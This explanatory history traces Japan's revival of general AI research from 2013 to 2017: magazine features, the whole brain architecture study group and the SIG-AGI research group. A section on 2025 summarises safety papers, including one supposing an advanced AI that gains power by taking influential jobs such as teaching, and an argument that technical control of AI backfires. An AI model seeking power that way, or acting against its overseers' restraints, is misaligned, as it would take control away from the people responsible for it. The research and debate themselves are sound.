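# The revival of artificial general intelligence research in Japan and its early safety discussions, 2013 to 2017

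## What general AI and the singularity meant, and where Japanese AI stood in 2012

Between 2012 and 2017, a small group of Japanese researchers made artificial general intelligence (AGI) an accepted research goal in their country. They did this through magazine issues, a study group, a company laboratory, a non-profit body, hackathons and an official special interest group inside Japan's learned society for AI. They also argued, among themselves and with critics, about whether AGI would take people's jobs or become dangerous, and what ethics its developers should follow. English-speaking researchers were having much the same argument, and it is unclear how far the Japanese one grew out of it.

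### General and narrow AI

The Japanese term for AGI is *hanyo jinko chino*. *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014), a four-page survey for a Japanese AI conference, uses it for AI designed to acquire many different skills, as opposed to AI designed from the start for a single task. Generality in this sense depends on the range of skills a system can learn, not how quickly or well it learns them, so a system that beat every human at chess but could learn nothing else would not count as general. Narrow AI is AI for one task or a small set of tasks. According to the introduction to *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a Future of Life Institute interview with Hiroshi Yamakawa, the survey's second author, a narrow system of the time could do one task such as internet search, driving or playing video games, but no system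 could do all of them.

AI research began with the goal of general intelligence. According to Arakawa and colleagues, early researchers expected to reach it by manipulating symbols. They would write facts and rules in a formal language and have a program draw conclusions from them. This was much harder than they had thought. A machine choosing an action must pick out the relevant facts from everything it has stored, which can take so long that it never acts. Philosophers call this the frame problem (Arakawa and colleagues leave open whether it affects only symbolic systems). In addition, the word "cup" means nothing to a machine until it is linked to what the machine's sensors detect, which is known as the symbol grounding problem. Nor could anyone explain well how the machine would acquire its knowledge in the first place. The rival approach, networks of simple units that learn from examples,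 was about as old. It was good at learning but poor at logic and language. Since neither approach seemed close to producing AGI, most researchers settled for systems that behave intelligently in one setting.

Interest in the old goal of general AI returned in the 2000s, with a collection of papers on AGI in 2006 and a yearly international conference from 2008. Arakawa and colleagues attributed this to faster computers and to progress in brain science, learning theory and robotics. By the time they wrote, there was also deep learning. A deep learning system is a network with many layers, each of which turns the output of the layer below into something more abstract. The network learns from data which features matter, so a programmer doesn't have to list them. The Japan Forum's *Technology Tackles Human Powers*, written for general readers, traces the excitement about deep learning to a 2006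 article by Geoffrey Hinton and his associates in Toronto and to results in image recognition in 2012. Deep learning appealed to people who wanted AGI because AI had never matched humans at recognising patterns, and this method seemed to be approaching human performance, with a layered structure that looked a little like the brain's cortex.

### The singularity, and two ways to use a brain

The singularity is the predicted point at which AI improves itself and people can no longer predict technology from past trends. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea, and people often follow him in dating it to 2045. His book about it had been available in Japanese since 2007. Arakawa and colleagues describe his singularity as the moment when AI has become general enough to create, by itself, artefacts more intelligent than it is. They also give his reasons for thinking it is near: information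 science advances geometrically, brain science has become a branch of information science, and researchers have already worked out the uniform structure of the cortex. They conclude that he gives no concrete recipe for building AGI.

Kurzweil's argument and the Japanese group's plans both drew on the brain, but there are very different ways to do this. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain in fine physical detail on a computer. It requires knowing how neurons behave and connect, but could in principle succeed without anyone understanding what any part of the brain is for. The survey cites a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which projected emulation around the middle of this century. Whole brain architecture (WBA), which the researcher Yuuji Ichisugi and others had begun to study in Japan, instead treats each organ of the brain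 as a machine-learning module, kept as simple as possible, and joins the modules as the brain joins its organs. This approach does not require the physical detail, but it does require a theory of what each organ computes.

### Japanese AI before the revival

Toshiyuki Sakai's group at Kyoto University was already working on vision, speech and language in the 1960s. At the 1970 Osaka Expo, the group showed what *The Best of AI in Japan* (Nishida, 2012) calls the world's first face-recognition system. *The JSAI and AI activity in Japan* (Mizoguchi, 2004) traces the start of the main wave of Japanese AI research to an international AI conference in Tokyo in 1979 and the Fifth Generation Computer project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started in 1982.

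The Fifth Generation project took a symbolic approach to AI. Its engineers built parallel computers for logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives what follows. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen over the decade to 1992, with around 100 young engineers. The project produced a parallel inference machine, a programming language and a legal reasoning system, among other things.

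Opinions differ on whether the Fifth Generation project failed. Takahira Yamaguchi, then president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), wrote "failure" followed by a question mark in his 2013 slides, *人の暮らしに関わるAI* ("AI in People's Lives"). He blamed the project for specialising too far in inference machines while having far too little knowledge to feed them. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, most admired the planning. The organisers brought together Japan's leading experts, collected what the best people abroad knew, built a consensus from it and passed the resulting plan to industry. A *New York Times* report of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces, credited the project with teaching hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers advanced computer science on the job. These judgements are compatible, because a project can train many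 engineers and still build the wrong machine.

MITI followed it with a second ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which matters more for what came later because Yamakawa worked in it. Otsu (1993), in *Toward Flexible Intelligence*, gives its aim as a foundation for "human-like flexible information processing", which is considerably broader than narrow AI. So although most of the field had given up on general intelligence by the 1990s, the Japanese state was funding research with a similar ambition under another name. Kanada (2004), who spent three years at the research centre in Tsukuba, north of Tokyo, recalls that the programme drew less attention than its predecessor, and regrets that its results had vanished from the web while those of the Fifth Generation were still there.

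Yamaguchi's slides divide the history of AI into booms and winters, when money and interest dried up. The first boom began in 1960, based on little more than hope and toy problems, and a winter followed from 1970. The second boom, the age of knowledge, began in 1980 with national projects and AI start-ups, and gave way to another winter in 1995. Accounts differ on how severe that winter was. According to the Japan Forum, research funding fell to zero, which is hard to reconcile with Yamaguchi's remark that basic research went on, or with two consecutive ten-year state programmes. Nishida dates the AI winter differently, placing 1986 to 1993 in the middle of it, though JSAI's membership grew in those years. He guesses that Japanese researchers depended more on the government and large companies, which took a longer view, but adds that nobody really knows.

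For 2010 onwards Yamaguchi wrote "third AI boom?", again with the question mark. He saw the arrival of AI that was specialised but powerful, thanks to faster computers, bigger storage, better networks and free software. In one of his examples, from the spring of 2013, a team of programs beat a team of human players of shogi, Japanese chess, by three games to one with one draw. In another, IBM's Watson, which had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined more than a hundred existing techniques, some of them twenty years old, and no single one stood out. He did not mention deep learning or AGI anywhere in the slides. Three years later, Yamakawa (2016) wrote in *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために* ("Learning from the brain how generality emerges") that deep learning had driven the third boom, and named general and brain-like AI as directions in which to take it further.

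Some people in the Japanese mainstream were thinking about general intelligence in 2012. Nishida, JSAI's president that year, lists "strong AI" among the great challenges that Japanese researchers were taking on, and offers a humanoid robot that sings and dances like a pop star as the practical milestone. He considers recovery from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami more pressing. He also warns that people had lost patience with failure, even in the long run, which made it hard to propose a project with no delivery date.

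### JSAI and its special interest groups

JSAI, the society both men presided over, was founded in 1986 and had about 3,000 members in 2012. Its annual convention drew around 600 people and more than 400 papers. There was no competitive review, and anyone could give a twenty-minute talk as long as the paper was relevant to AI and not offensive. This helped people with an unfashionable subject like AGI, who could talk about it without first persuading a committee that it was respectable.

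Between conventions the society works through special interest groups (SIGs), which JSAI sorts into numbered types. A Type 1 group covers an established field, such as knowledge-based systems, and distributes its papers in book form. A Type 2 group is run autonomously by its organiser so that it can keep up with a fast-moving subject. A Type 3 group has a set goal and an end date. In 2012 Nishida counted four regular groups, thirteen topic-oriented ones and one project-oriented one, which looks like the same division under older names. The group on AGI, SIG-AGI, is a Type 2 group, so official status let its founders use the society's name and still run the group themselves. JSAI's *一般社団法人人工知能学会の研究会への投稿論文等に関する著作権規程* (2017), its copyright rule for the groups, transfers copyright to the society for Type 1 papers and leaves it with the authors for the other types. However, the rule dates only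 from July 2017, almost two years after SIG-AGI's recognition.

### When the English safety terms appeared

The dates of the vocabulary matter because a Japanese text from 2013 cannot have borrowed a phrase that English speakers began to use in 2014.

"Friendly AI" is the oldest of the terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a first draft to a mailing list on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, where he said he had planned the paper the previous September. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on the KurzweilAI website on 3 May. The full text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed on 15 June. It defines the term as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.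 Yudkowsky stated that the term described outward behaviour and implied no particular internal design. By January 2013 it had its own Wikipedia entry, *Friendly artificial intelligence*, which defined it in terms of AGI and quoted the leading AI textbook on the idea. Anyone in Japan who searched for AGI in English in 2013 could easily have come across it.

The "control problem" is the question of how people can keep control of a machine more capable than they are. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the phrase common. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) dates the book to 2014 and treats it as the work that, until about 2019, had shown the world that AI safety was worth a book. The words are ordinary enough that somebody surely combined them earlier, but the phrase became the standard name for a research problem only in 2014 or later.

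"Value alignment" means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. The term came into public use that same autumn through the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine*, published on 14 November, Russell (2014) proposed that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", a passage the Future of Humanity Institute quoted. One method he suggested, in a piece for Edge, was to have a robot learn what its owner values by watching. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would infer that the owner values coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

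It is unclear who coined the term "AI alignment". According to a discussion thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI's drafts changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014, and Russell's essay falls between those dates. One participant remembers Russell suggesting the word to MIRI, but another asked Russell in person, and he denied having coined it. The term spread slowly. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016 while still preferring "AI control", and it came into general use only from 2018.

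By 2013, Japanese researchers could have been reading about "Friendly AI" for twelve years, but no field was yet called "value alignment."

### Independent origin and diffusion

An idea can appear in a country because people there thought of it (independent origin) or because it reached them from elsewhere (diffusion). Citations are the easiest evidence of diffusion to check. If a Japanese paper on the dangers of AI cites Bostrom, some diffusion has taken place. The next easiest is personal contact, such as a visit, a shared conference or correspondence, which has to come before the text it is supposed to explain. The best evidence of independent origin is a reason for worry, or a remedy, that nobody writing in English had yet put forward.

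The 2014 survey takes the idea of AGI largely from abroad, citing Kurzweil and the researchers behind the international conference, while for WBA it cites Ichisugi. It also cites Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, but only for a forecast of when emulation might arrive, and nothing in the survey's four pages concerns danger or control. A citation is evidence only for the spread of the idea it refers to, so this one doesn't show that Oxford's worries about AI had reached Japan by 2014.

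The lack of a citation is even weaker evidence of independence, because people often don't cite what they have read, particularly in slides and interviews, which make up much of the Japanese record. A missing English term doesn't prove much either, since the worry is older than its names. One participant in the thread on "alignment" traces it to Norbert Wiener in the 1960s. Two countries can also draw on the same films and comics. In an interview with the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, the Japan Economic Foundation supposes that children got their dreams of talking robots from Hollywood or, in Japan, from *Astro Boy*. A fear of rebellious machines in a Japanese text may have come from such films and comics rather than from work in Oxford or Berkeley, but it would still be a poor example of independent thought about AI safety.

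## From a conference debate to an official research group, 2012 to 2015

### The singularity debate of September 2012

The route to an official AGI research group began in September 2012, when a Topos conference took up the singularity. Topos conferences bring business people and researchers together to discuss worldwide problems across disciplines, according to a 2018 *Fujitsu Journal* report on a later one. A research organisation called the World Wise Web Initiative runs the conferences, and Noboru Konno, a professor at Tama University, started and moderates them.

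JSAI published the debate in its magazine eight months later, in a feature called "Singularity Age: Coevolution with Superhuman Intelligence". In the contents list of JSAI's *Journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Vol. 28 No. 3* (2013), every talk has a translator, even those by Japanese speakers, so the articles are probably write-ups of what people said on stage. Hiroshi Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu Laboratories, translated two of the talks and edited the feature with Hiroaki Wagatsuma and Michiko Yoshida.

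The debate was titled "Human Intelligence vs. Computers" and had three parts. Dutton, Maeno and colleagues (2013), in *Origin of Singularity*, discussed why people had tried to create AI at all. The panel then discussed the essential difference between a human brain and a computer. In the last part, *The Future of Singularity*, Dutton, Jacobstein and colleagues (2013) discussed the coevolution of people and computers. It fills twelve pages of the magazine, while the first part fills five.

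In *Editors' Introduction to "Singularity Age"*, Yamakawa, Wagatsuma and Yoshida (2013) put "coevolution", an unusual word for this subject, at the head of the whole feature. In biology, two species coevolve when each shapes the evolution of the other. Applied to people and computers, the word suggests that both will change and that neither has to command the other, whereas the control problem is based on the assumption that people should stay in command. The Japanese title, roughly "together with intelligence that surpasses people", is just as peaceable. A title doesn't settle what each speaker thought, and coevolution can go badly for one side, as it can with parasites and their hosts.

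Much of the discussion came from abroad. Three of the five panellists worked at foreign institutions: William Dutton at the Oxford Internet Institute, Elizabeth Churchill at Yahoo! Research and Neil Jacobstein at Singularity University, a Californian school that Kurzweil helped to found. The forecaster Paul Saffo, the computer scientist Alan Kay and the philosopher Catherine Malabou were among those who sent video messages. None of these people belonged to MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, so Kurzweil's subject reached Japan by this route without the safety researchers who had taken it up. The Japanese contributions covered more local subjects. The former shogi champion Kunio Yonenaga spoke about having lost to a computer, and the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka spoke about Eastern and Western knowledge.

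Another article in the feature was Yamakawa's report on two AGI conferences, AGI-12 and AGI Impact. AGI-12, the fifth of the yearly international conferences, was held in Oxford in 2012 and chaired by the American researcher Ben Goertzel. According to *Dentsu-ho*, a magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, attending it prompted Yamakawa to start AGI activities in Japan. He had a paper in the proceedings about how the hippocampus might inspire a part of an AGI. In an August 2015 interview with *Dentsu-ho*, he said that he had wanted to create an intelligence with the creativity of the human brain since his early days at Fujitsu, which he joined in 1992. In Oxford he found a name for this earlier ambition and an existing community.

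### Brain science and deep learning

Yamakawa could bring AGI into JSAI because he was already active there. At its 2013 convention, he and Koji Morikawa of Panasonic ran a session, then in its third year, on brain science and AI. As a graduate student he had studied reinforcement learning with neural networks, in which the networks learn by trial and error from rewards. From about 2007 he took part in a project with the RIKEN research institute that used brain experiments to investigate intuition in shogi.

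In *OS-05「脳科学とAI」* ("Brain Science and AI"), Yamakawa (2013) counted 17 talks, the most so far, and 40 to 60 people in the room. Most of the talks had nothing to do with general intelligence. They covered brain-wave sensors, ways to read a person's intentions from brain signals, and a combination of questionnaires with neuromarketing. One talk was about extracting local data for general-purpose AI. The association with brain measurement helped people interested in AGI, because brain measurement was accepted as proper science.

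The session ended with an invited talk by Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) on the similarities and differences between the cerebral cortex and deep learning. People stood at the back. Ichisugi said it was a misconception that the brain is hard to understand. He said that neuroscientists had already gathered a great deal of knowledge, that the brain's processing was probably simpler than people expected, and that he did not think computers fell far short of the power needed to simulate it. Someone still had to work out how the brain functions, he said, and AI researchers should join in.

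Ichisugi also argued from the evolution of the eye. The retina does less processing in higher animals than in lower ones. He thought this was because the cortex had become more general and taken over the work. He saw a parallel in deep learning, which had also become more general and could accept rawer data than earlier systems, which needed someone to prepare the input. This is an analogy rather than evidence, but it is a good one for engineers who had spent years preparing inputs by hand.

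Deep learning gave supporters of AGI a new argument. Different areas of the cortex do different jobs, yet their circuitry is nearly the same. This suggests that one learning method underlies many skills, which is what a general AI would need. Deep learning uses cortex-like layers, so perhaps engineers had found a first piece of that method. Arakawa and colleagues set out most of this argument in their 2014 survey, and report high hopes that explaining the cortical circuit would be a shortcut to AGI.

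The last step is weak because a network that recognises images may resemble the cortex only in having layers, and recognising images is only one kind of skill. Not everyone in the group shared Ichisugi's confidence about the brain. The survey, which Yamakawa co-wrote, concedes that nobody understood the brain well enough to build a brain-like computer just by copying it, but treats the brain as a strong source of hints.

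Toshihiro Kamishima and Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, began a series of survey papers on deep learning in the same issue of the magazine as the singularity feature. The series starts directly after Yamakawa's report on the AGI conferences. In his account of the 2013 session, Yamakawa described the American BRAIN Initiative and the European Human Brain Project, both announced that year, as ten-year efforts, funded on the scale of ten billion yen a year, that were trying to strengthen their ties with AI.

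### A reading circle and a study group

In July 2013 some of these researchers formed a reading circle. They worked through the 2006 collection of papers on AGI that Goertzel had edited with Cassio Pennachin, and Goertzel was the guest at their second meeting. This was a clear case of ideas about AGI spreading to Japan from abroad. The circle had no official standing, and for its first two years it mainly surveyed what others had written.

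The study group on whole brain architecture began separately. Yamakawa told *Dentsu-ho* that in the summer of 2013 he, Ichisugi and Matsuo started to discuss whether brain-like AI was feasible, given the progress in deep learning and neuroscience. They opened the discussion to others with a first meeting on 19 December 2013. According to Arakawa and colleagues, the study group pursued AGI through two methods, WBA and Yamakawa's "theory-guided neurocomputing". In the second method, a researcher starts from a computation of interest, finds the brain circuit that seems to perform it, and uses the circuit as a hint for a new algorithm. The two series of meetings ran at the same time, and Yamakawa was involved in both.

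The definition of AGI and the literature on it came from abroad through the reading circle, but the brain-based plan had older Japanese roots. Ichisugi had been publishing on his model of the cortex since 2007, and the convention session on brain science dated from 2011. Ichisugi drew on foreign neuroscience, as everyone in the field did, but the idea that AI researchers should look at the brain did not come to him from Oxford.

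The study group also changed its organisers' beliefs, or at least how firmly they held them. In slides of May 2015, *全脳アーキテクチャと大脳皮質モデル BESOM の実用化研究の構想* ("A Plan for Practical Research on Whole Brain Architecture and the Cortex Model BESOM"), Ichisugi (2015) wrote that a year and a half of meetings had left him with the personal impression that there was no great obstacle to imitating the architecture of the whole brain. He called the existing models of the brain's main organs incomplete, but thought it was time to try joining them. The meetings were not a severe test of the plan, since the speakers were people interested in it.

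### The AGI issue of May 2014

In May 2013, the magazine's main feature was about agent technology, and the singularity ran beside it under a Japanese heading that means "special project". A year later, AGI was the main feature. The contents list of JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3* (2014) names Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, as the feature's editors.

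They opened with two translations. The first was an overview of the field by Goertzel, and the second was a roadmap that American and European researchers had published in English in 2012. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2014) derives the main themes of AGI from developmental psychology, so that a machine would acquire abilities in roughly the order a child does. It then picks tasks and environments for testing the machine and proposes seven scenarios as milestones. Seven people from seven Japanese institutions, including Honda's research institute and three universities, translated the roadmap, which gives some idea of how far the interest had spread beyond Yamakawa's circle of friends.

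The rest of the feature was by people working in Japan. Naoya Arakawa and Rafal Rzepka reported on the AGI conference of 2013. Ryota Kobayashi and Akiko Aizawa explained the mathematical theory of a universal agent, and the astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda wrote about 2045 as the year when computers surpass humankind. Hitoshi Matsubara, a senior figure in Japanese AI, wrote about what he expected from AGI. Yamakawa and Ichise closed with a report on the Japanese meetings.

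In the same month, JSAI's convention in Matsuyama included a session titled "AGI and its social impact". The first paper was the survey by Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise. Ichisugi spoke on whether WBA could lead to AGI. Matsuda (2014), in *2045 年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), started from Kurzweil's dates and discussed what they would mean for human life. The cautious survey and Matsuda's speculation were probably an odd combination, but sceptical listeners could attend for the engineering and ignore the rest.

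### What the survey concluded

Arakawa and colleagues describe four obstacles to AGI. Two of them, the frame problem and the symbol grounding problem, were familiar from the history of AI. The third is language. Symbolic systems need categories to have sharp definitions, but many everyday categories depend on how close a thing is to a typical example. A sparrow, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Networks that learn from examples can handle fuzzy categories, but they have trouble with how a finite set of rules produces endless new sentences.

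The fourth obstacle is imagination, people's ability to represent situations that are not in front of them, such as the past, the future or another person's thoughts. The survey links this ability to understanding other minds and to social intelligence. A machine without it might recognise everything in a room but be unable to consider what would happen if somebody left.

The paper accepts a range of methods. It begins with cognitive architectures, programs that model the whole of cognition at once, such as Soar or Goertzel's OpenCog. Planning shows the difficulty of that approach. Working out a large plan in full detail before starting wastes effort, and the plan fails as soon as circumstances change. Some architectures therefore begin with an abstract intention and fill in each step only when they need it.

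The paper turns next to robots, because a body gives words something to refer to and lets researchers study development as it happens in infants. In machine learning, it names the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning as one of the hottest areas, citing a 2013 study in which a network learned to play Atari games. It discusses brain-inspired work at the greatest length, separating projects that reproduce biology on a large scale from those that aim to reproduce only the brain's computations, and it places WBA in the second group.

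The most abstract approach is the universal theory that Kobayashi and Aizawa explained in the magazine. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised its model agent, AIXI. The agent considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, and gives a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all these programs. This calculation is uncomputable, so no real computer can carry it out. Arakawa and colleagues call the theory impractical, though people keep discussing it as the extreme case of general intelligence.

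They do not favor one approach. They say AGI needs combined findings from robotics, pattern recognition, learning theory, linguistics, psychology and brain science, and they advise each researcher to learn the basics of the others' fields. They also want better tests than the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in a text chat, because it rewards deception and cannot measure physical abilities. They prefer contests such as RoboCup@Home, where robots carry out complex household tasks with people around. They think Japan is well placed for this work because of its strength in robotics.

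The group was more sceptical of forecasts than anyone else in this episode. Polls of experts between 2009 and 2011 put AGI a few decades away. The group distrusted such predictions because, according to a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, experts had been placing AGI a few decades ahead for decades. It concluded that anyone who wants to offer more than a hope should list the functions that make up cognition, list the methods available for each, and look at the gaps.

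### How AGI became respectable, and who objected

The supporters helped edit the society's magazine. Yamakawa edited both features, Ichise co-edited the one on AGI, and Matsuo was an editor of the deep learning series. Two years later Yamakawa was again among the editors when JSAI and the Information Processing Society of Japan planned a joint feature on what AI is. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 31 No.5* (2016) includes an article on "humane" AI and AGI in that feature, so by then AGI was part of the two societies' general explanation of their field.

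The editors of a feature can choose friendly contributors, so a friendly feature can make a subject look established but is poor evidence of what the other members thought. None of the titles in the two features expresses opposition to AGI, and signs of doubt are mostly indirect. Ichisugi began his 2013 talk by arguing against the belief that the brain was too hard, probably because people in the room held it. According to the 2015 symposium announcement, people had thought AGI difficult to achieve.

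As late as September 2017, a group of volunteers complained at a SIG-AGI meeting that companies, scientists and academic societies still hardly understood how important AGI was. The volunteers were promoting a plan to fund AGI research through a blockchain, so they had a reason to see others as complacent. Still, their complaint fits the view that most of the society was indifferent to AGI rather than hostile. JSAI's open convention and self-run groups made indifference easy, since members who thought AGI was nonsense could attend other sessions.

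### Recognition in September 2015

By 2015 the meetings were developing into formal organisations. The media company Dwango had already opened an AI laboratory under Yamakawa. In May 2015 JSAI's convention held a two-part session on AGI, with one part on models of the hippocampus and the other mainly on social and ethical questions. In August the study group's organisers set up a non-profit body, WBAI, and in September JSAI recognised the reading circle's successor as its special interest group on AGI.

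The group held its founding symposium on the morning of Wednesday, 30 September 2015, at the National Institute of Informatics. It lasted an hour and three quarters, and admission was free. Yamakawa, the group's chair, opened it. Goertzel, by then chairman of the AGI Society, gave the main talk, an hour on the value of a body for AGI and whether a robotic or virtual body is better. Ichise, the chief secretary, had fifteen minutes to present the state of AGI research, and the audience had another fifteen for discussion. Afterwards, people from several groups, including OpenCog and WBAI, talked about working together on open AGI research. The group's other officers were Arakawa, who had joined Yamakawa at Dwango, and Satoru Shimada of the company ZMP.

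In its announcement, SIG-AGI (2015) gave two reasons for having the group. AGI research was gaining momentum, mainly in Europe and America, and recent progress in deep learning had made AGI, previously considered hard to achieve, a field worth investing in, where innovations could be expected. Neither the announcement nor the morning's programme mentions danger. The group's general description of itself does mention the singularity, as a second subject on which research was growing abroad.

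JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 31 No.1* (2016) published a report on the symposium by Fumito Nitto beside notices of new groups on web science and on AI in medicine. This ordinary treatment was probably an achievement for a subject that most researchers had abandoned decades earlier.

### What the group discussed, 2015 to 2017

SIG-AGI held seven meetings between December 2015 and the end of 2017. Six of them had at least 48 papers in total, according to the society's contents pages, including JSAI's *The 2nd SIG-AGI* (2016), *The 3rd SIG-AGI* (2016), *The 5th SIG-AGI* (2017) and *The 7th SIG-AGI* (2017).

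| Meeting | Date | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | December 2015 | 12 |
| 2nd | 27 March 2016 | at least 4 |
| 3rd | 11 September 2016 | at least 5 |
| 5th | 26 March 2017 | at least 8 |
| 6th | 14 September 2017 | 11 |
| 7th | 21 November 2017 | at least 8 |

The total excludes the fourth meeting. Several figures are minimums because the English contents lists can omit papers. The English list for the second meeting has two entries, but the Japanese list includes a paper numbered 4.

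Among 22 of the 48 papers, seven are on machine learning, five on robots and their interactions with people, four on society and the organisation of research, three on the theory of general intelligence, two on how to test it and one on the brain. These proportions are rough because the 22 include every paper from the sixth meeting and half of those from the first, but only one or two from each of the others. The one brain paper is about the cerebellum as a general machine for learning movement, but the group was probably more interested in the brain than this count suggests.

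The first meeting opened with talks on society. *Artificial General Intelligence and Social Design* (Sakurai, 2015) was about lost jobs, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Ema, 2015) was about preparing for risks before a crisis, and another speaker discussed economic growth and incomes. The rest of the programme was more technical. In *一般事前知識についての考察* ("Thoughts on Generic Prior Knowledge"), Yamakawa (2015) asked what an AGI could assume about any task before seeing any data. He answered that all tasks take place in the same physical world, so the constraints of physics can serve as knowledge that is always valid.

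The definition of AGI raised the problem of how to test for it. *A Study of Evaluation Method for Cognitive Architectures* (2015) proposed comparing architectures using the CHC model, which psychologists use to divide human intelligence into separate abilities. At the second meeting, Sakai, Arakawa and Yamakawa (2016) pointed out a flaw in any test that measures only performance. A programmer can pass it by building in knowledge about each task. The result is what they call a "Big Switch Statement", a long list of special cases that scores as well as a general system without being general. They therefore wanted to examine how a program had acquired its knowledge as well as what it could do.

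By the sixth meeting, in September 2017, the programme had become younger and more playful. JSAI's *第6回汎用人工知能研究会* (2017) lists four papers on robots, four on machine learning and language, two on the theory behind AIXI, and the blockchain proposal. Masahiko Osawa and colleagues suggested Minidora, a small character from the cartoon *Doraemon*, as a milestone on the way to AGI. Minidora cannot speak a human language and needs people's help, so it is a more modest target than an artificial adult. A related paper tested whether a robot without speech could play *shiritori*, a game in which each word must begin with the last sound of the one before. The rules restrict the possible answers so much that players could guess what the robot meant, and the experiment suggested that the game was playable.

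Another speaker, Satoshi Hikita, tested an earlier claim that a program driven by curiosity, with no outside reward, learns skills that carry over to new settings. The original researchers had tested it on two stages of *Super Mario Bros.* Hikita tried more and confirmed the claim. No paper at this meeting dealt with danger or control.

### The group in 2025

SIG-AGI is still active and met three times in 2025. The March meeting had seven papers (JSAI, *The 29th SIG-AGI*, 2025), and the 1 December meeting had ten (JSAI, *The 31st SIG-AGI*, 2025). Some of the founders still pursue their original plans. At the 28th meeting, in December 2024, Ichisugi and colleagues presented *複雑な知能を生み出す極限まで簡素化された環境の設計* ("Designing an Environment Simplified to the Limit that Produces Complex Intelligence") (2024), which describes a brain-like AGI that would run in a very simple game world. Ichisugi criticised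 large language models for weak reasoning and argued that more data and parameters would not fix it. His examples were GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, so the criticism is evidence of his view at the time, not of what current systems can do. At the December 2025 meeting, Arakawa presented an agent that learns words by watching figures move on a screen, a small version of the grounding problem from the 2014 survey.

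The subjects around them have changed a good deal. Five of the ten papers in December 2025 concern alignment, the control of AI or the rights of AI systems. One, by Inoue Misaki, considers an advanced AI that gains power by taking influential jobs such as teaching, rather than by seizing resources. The paper builds on instrumental convergence, the idea from the English-language safety literature that agents with very different goals would all find power useful.

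Yamakawa himself now writes about control. In his "Boomerang Paradox", he argues that attempts to control an AI may make it harder to control, and he recommends putting more effort into relationships with AI systems than into technical restraint. He estimates that the difficulty starts to rise steeply once an AI is 2.0 to 2.5 times as capable as people. By his own account, his estimates rest on three to five historical cases and still need testing, so that figure deserves little weight. His preference for relationships over command is close to the "coevolution" of the 2013 feature, though he now presents it as a response to a danger.

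At the same meeting, Tomohiro Inoue argued that Japan must have its own "sovereign AGI" because countries that depend on imported AGI could stagnate or decline.

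## The plan to build general AI on the model of the brain

The founders of the study group thought that most of the parts of a general AI already existed. Neuroscientists had come to describe each main organ of the brain as a different kind of learning machine, and engineers had algorithms of each kind. Ichisugi (2014) wrote in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence* that models, though incomplete, already existed for every brain organ that matters for intelligence.

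### From organs to modules

Under the whole brain architecture (WBA) method, a researcher looks for the simplest learning algorithm that would do the job of one part of the brain, and the team then connects the resulting modules on a shared software platform laid out like the brain.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make a good example. An animal has to choose actions that lead to reward, even when the reward comes much later. Reinforcement learning has a standard method for this with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. After each action the program calculates an error:

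δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions before and after the action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A positive error means things went better than predicted, so the program raises its prediction for the earlier situation and makes the action more likely in future. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, matches these components to anatomy. One set of neurons in the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, corresponds to the component that calculates the value of each action, and a dopamine signal corresponds to the error δ. A programmer can build this module without simulating neurons.

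Ichisugi (2014), in *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The Cerebral Cortex and Deep Learning"), slides for the study group's second meeting, proposed candidates for the other organs too:

| Organ | Candidate algorithms | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Self-organising map, independent component analysis, Bayesian network | Find structure in data without labels |
| Basal ganglia, amygdala | Reinforcement learning | Learn from reward what is worth doing |
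| Cerebellum | Perceptron, liquid state machine | Learn which output should follow an input or a sequence of inputs |
| Hippocampus | Auto-associative network | Recall a whole memory from part of it |

He also matched algorithms to areas within the cortex. He assigned deep learning to the visual areas and hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a large task into smaller ones, to the motor areas. For the prefrontal cortex, which people need for planning, he wrote "state transition machine?", and for the language areas he wrote "chart parser?", a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. He put question marks after both, and planning and language are two of the abilities that a general AI would need most.

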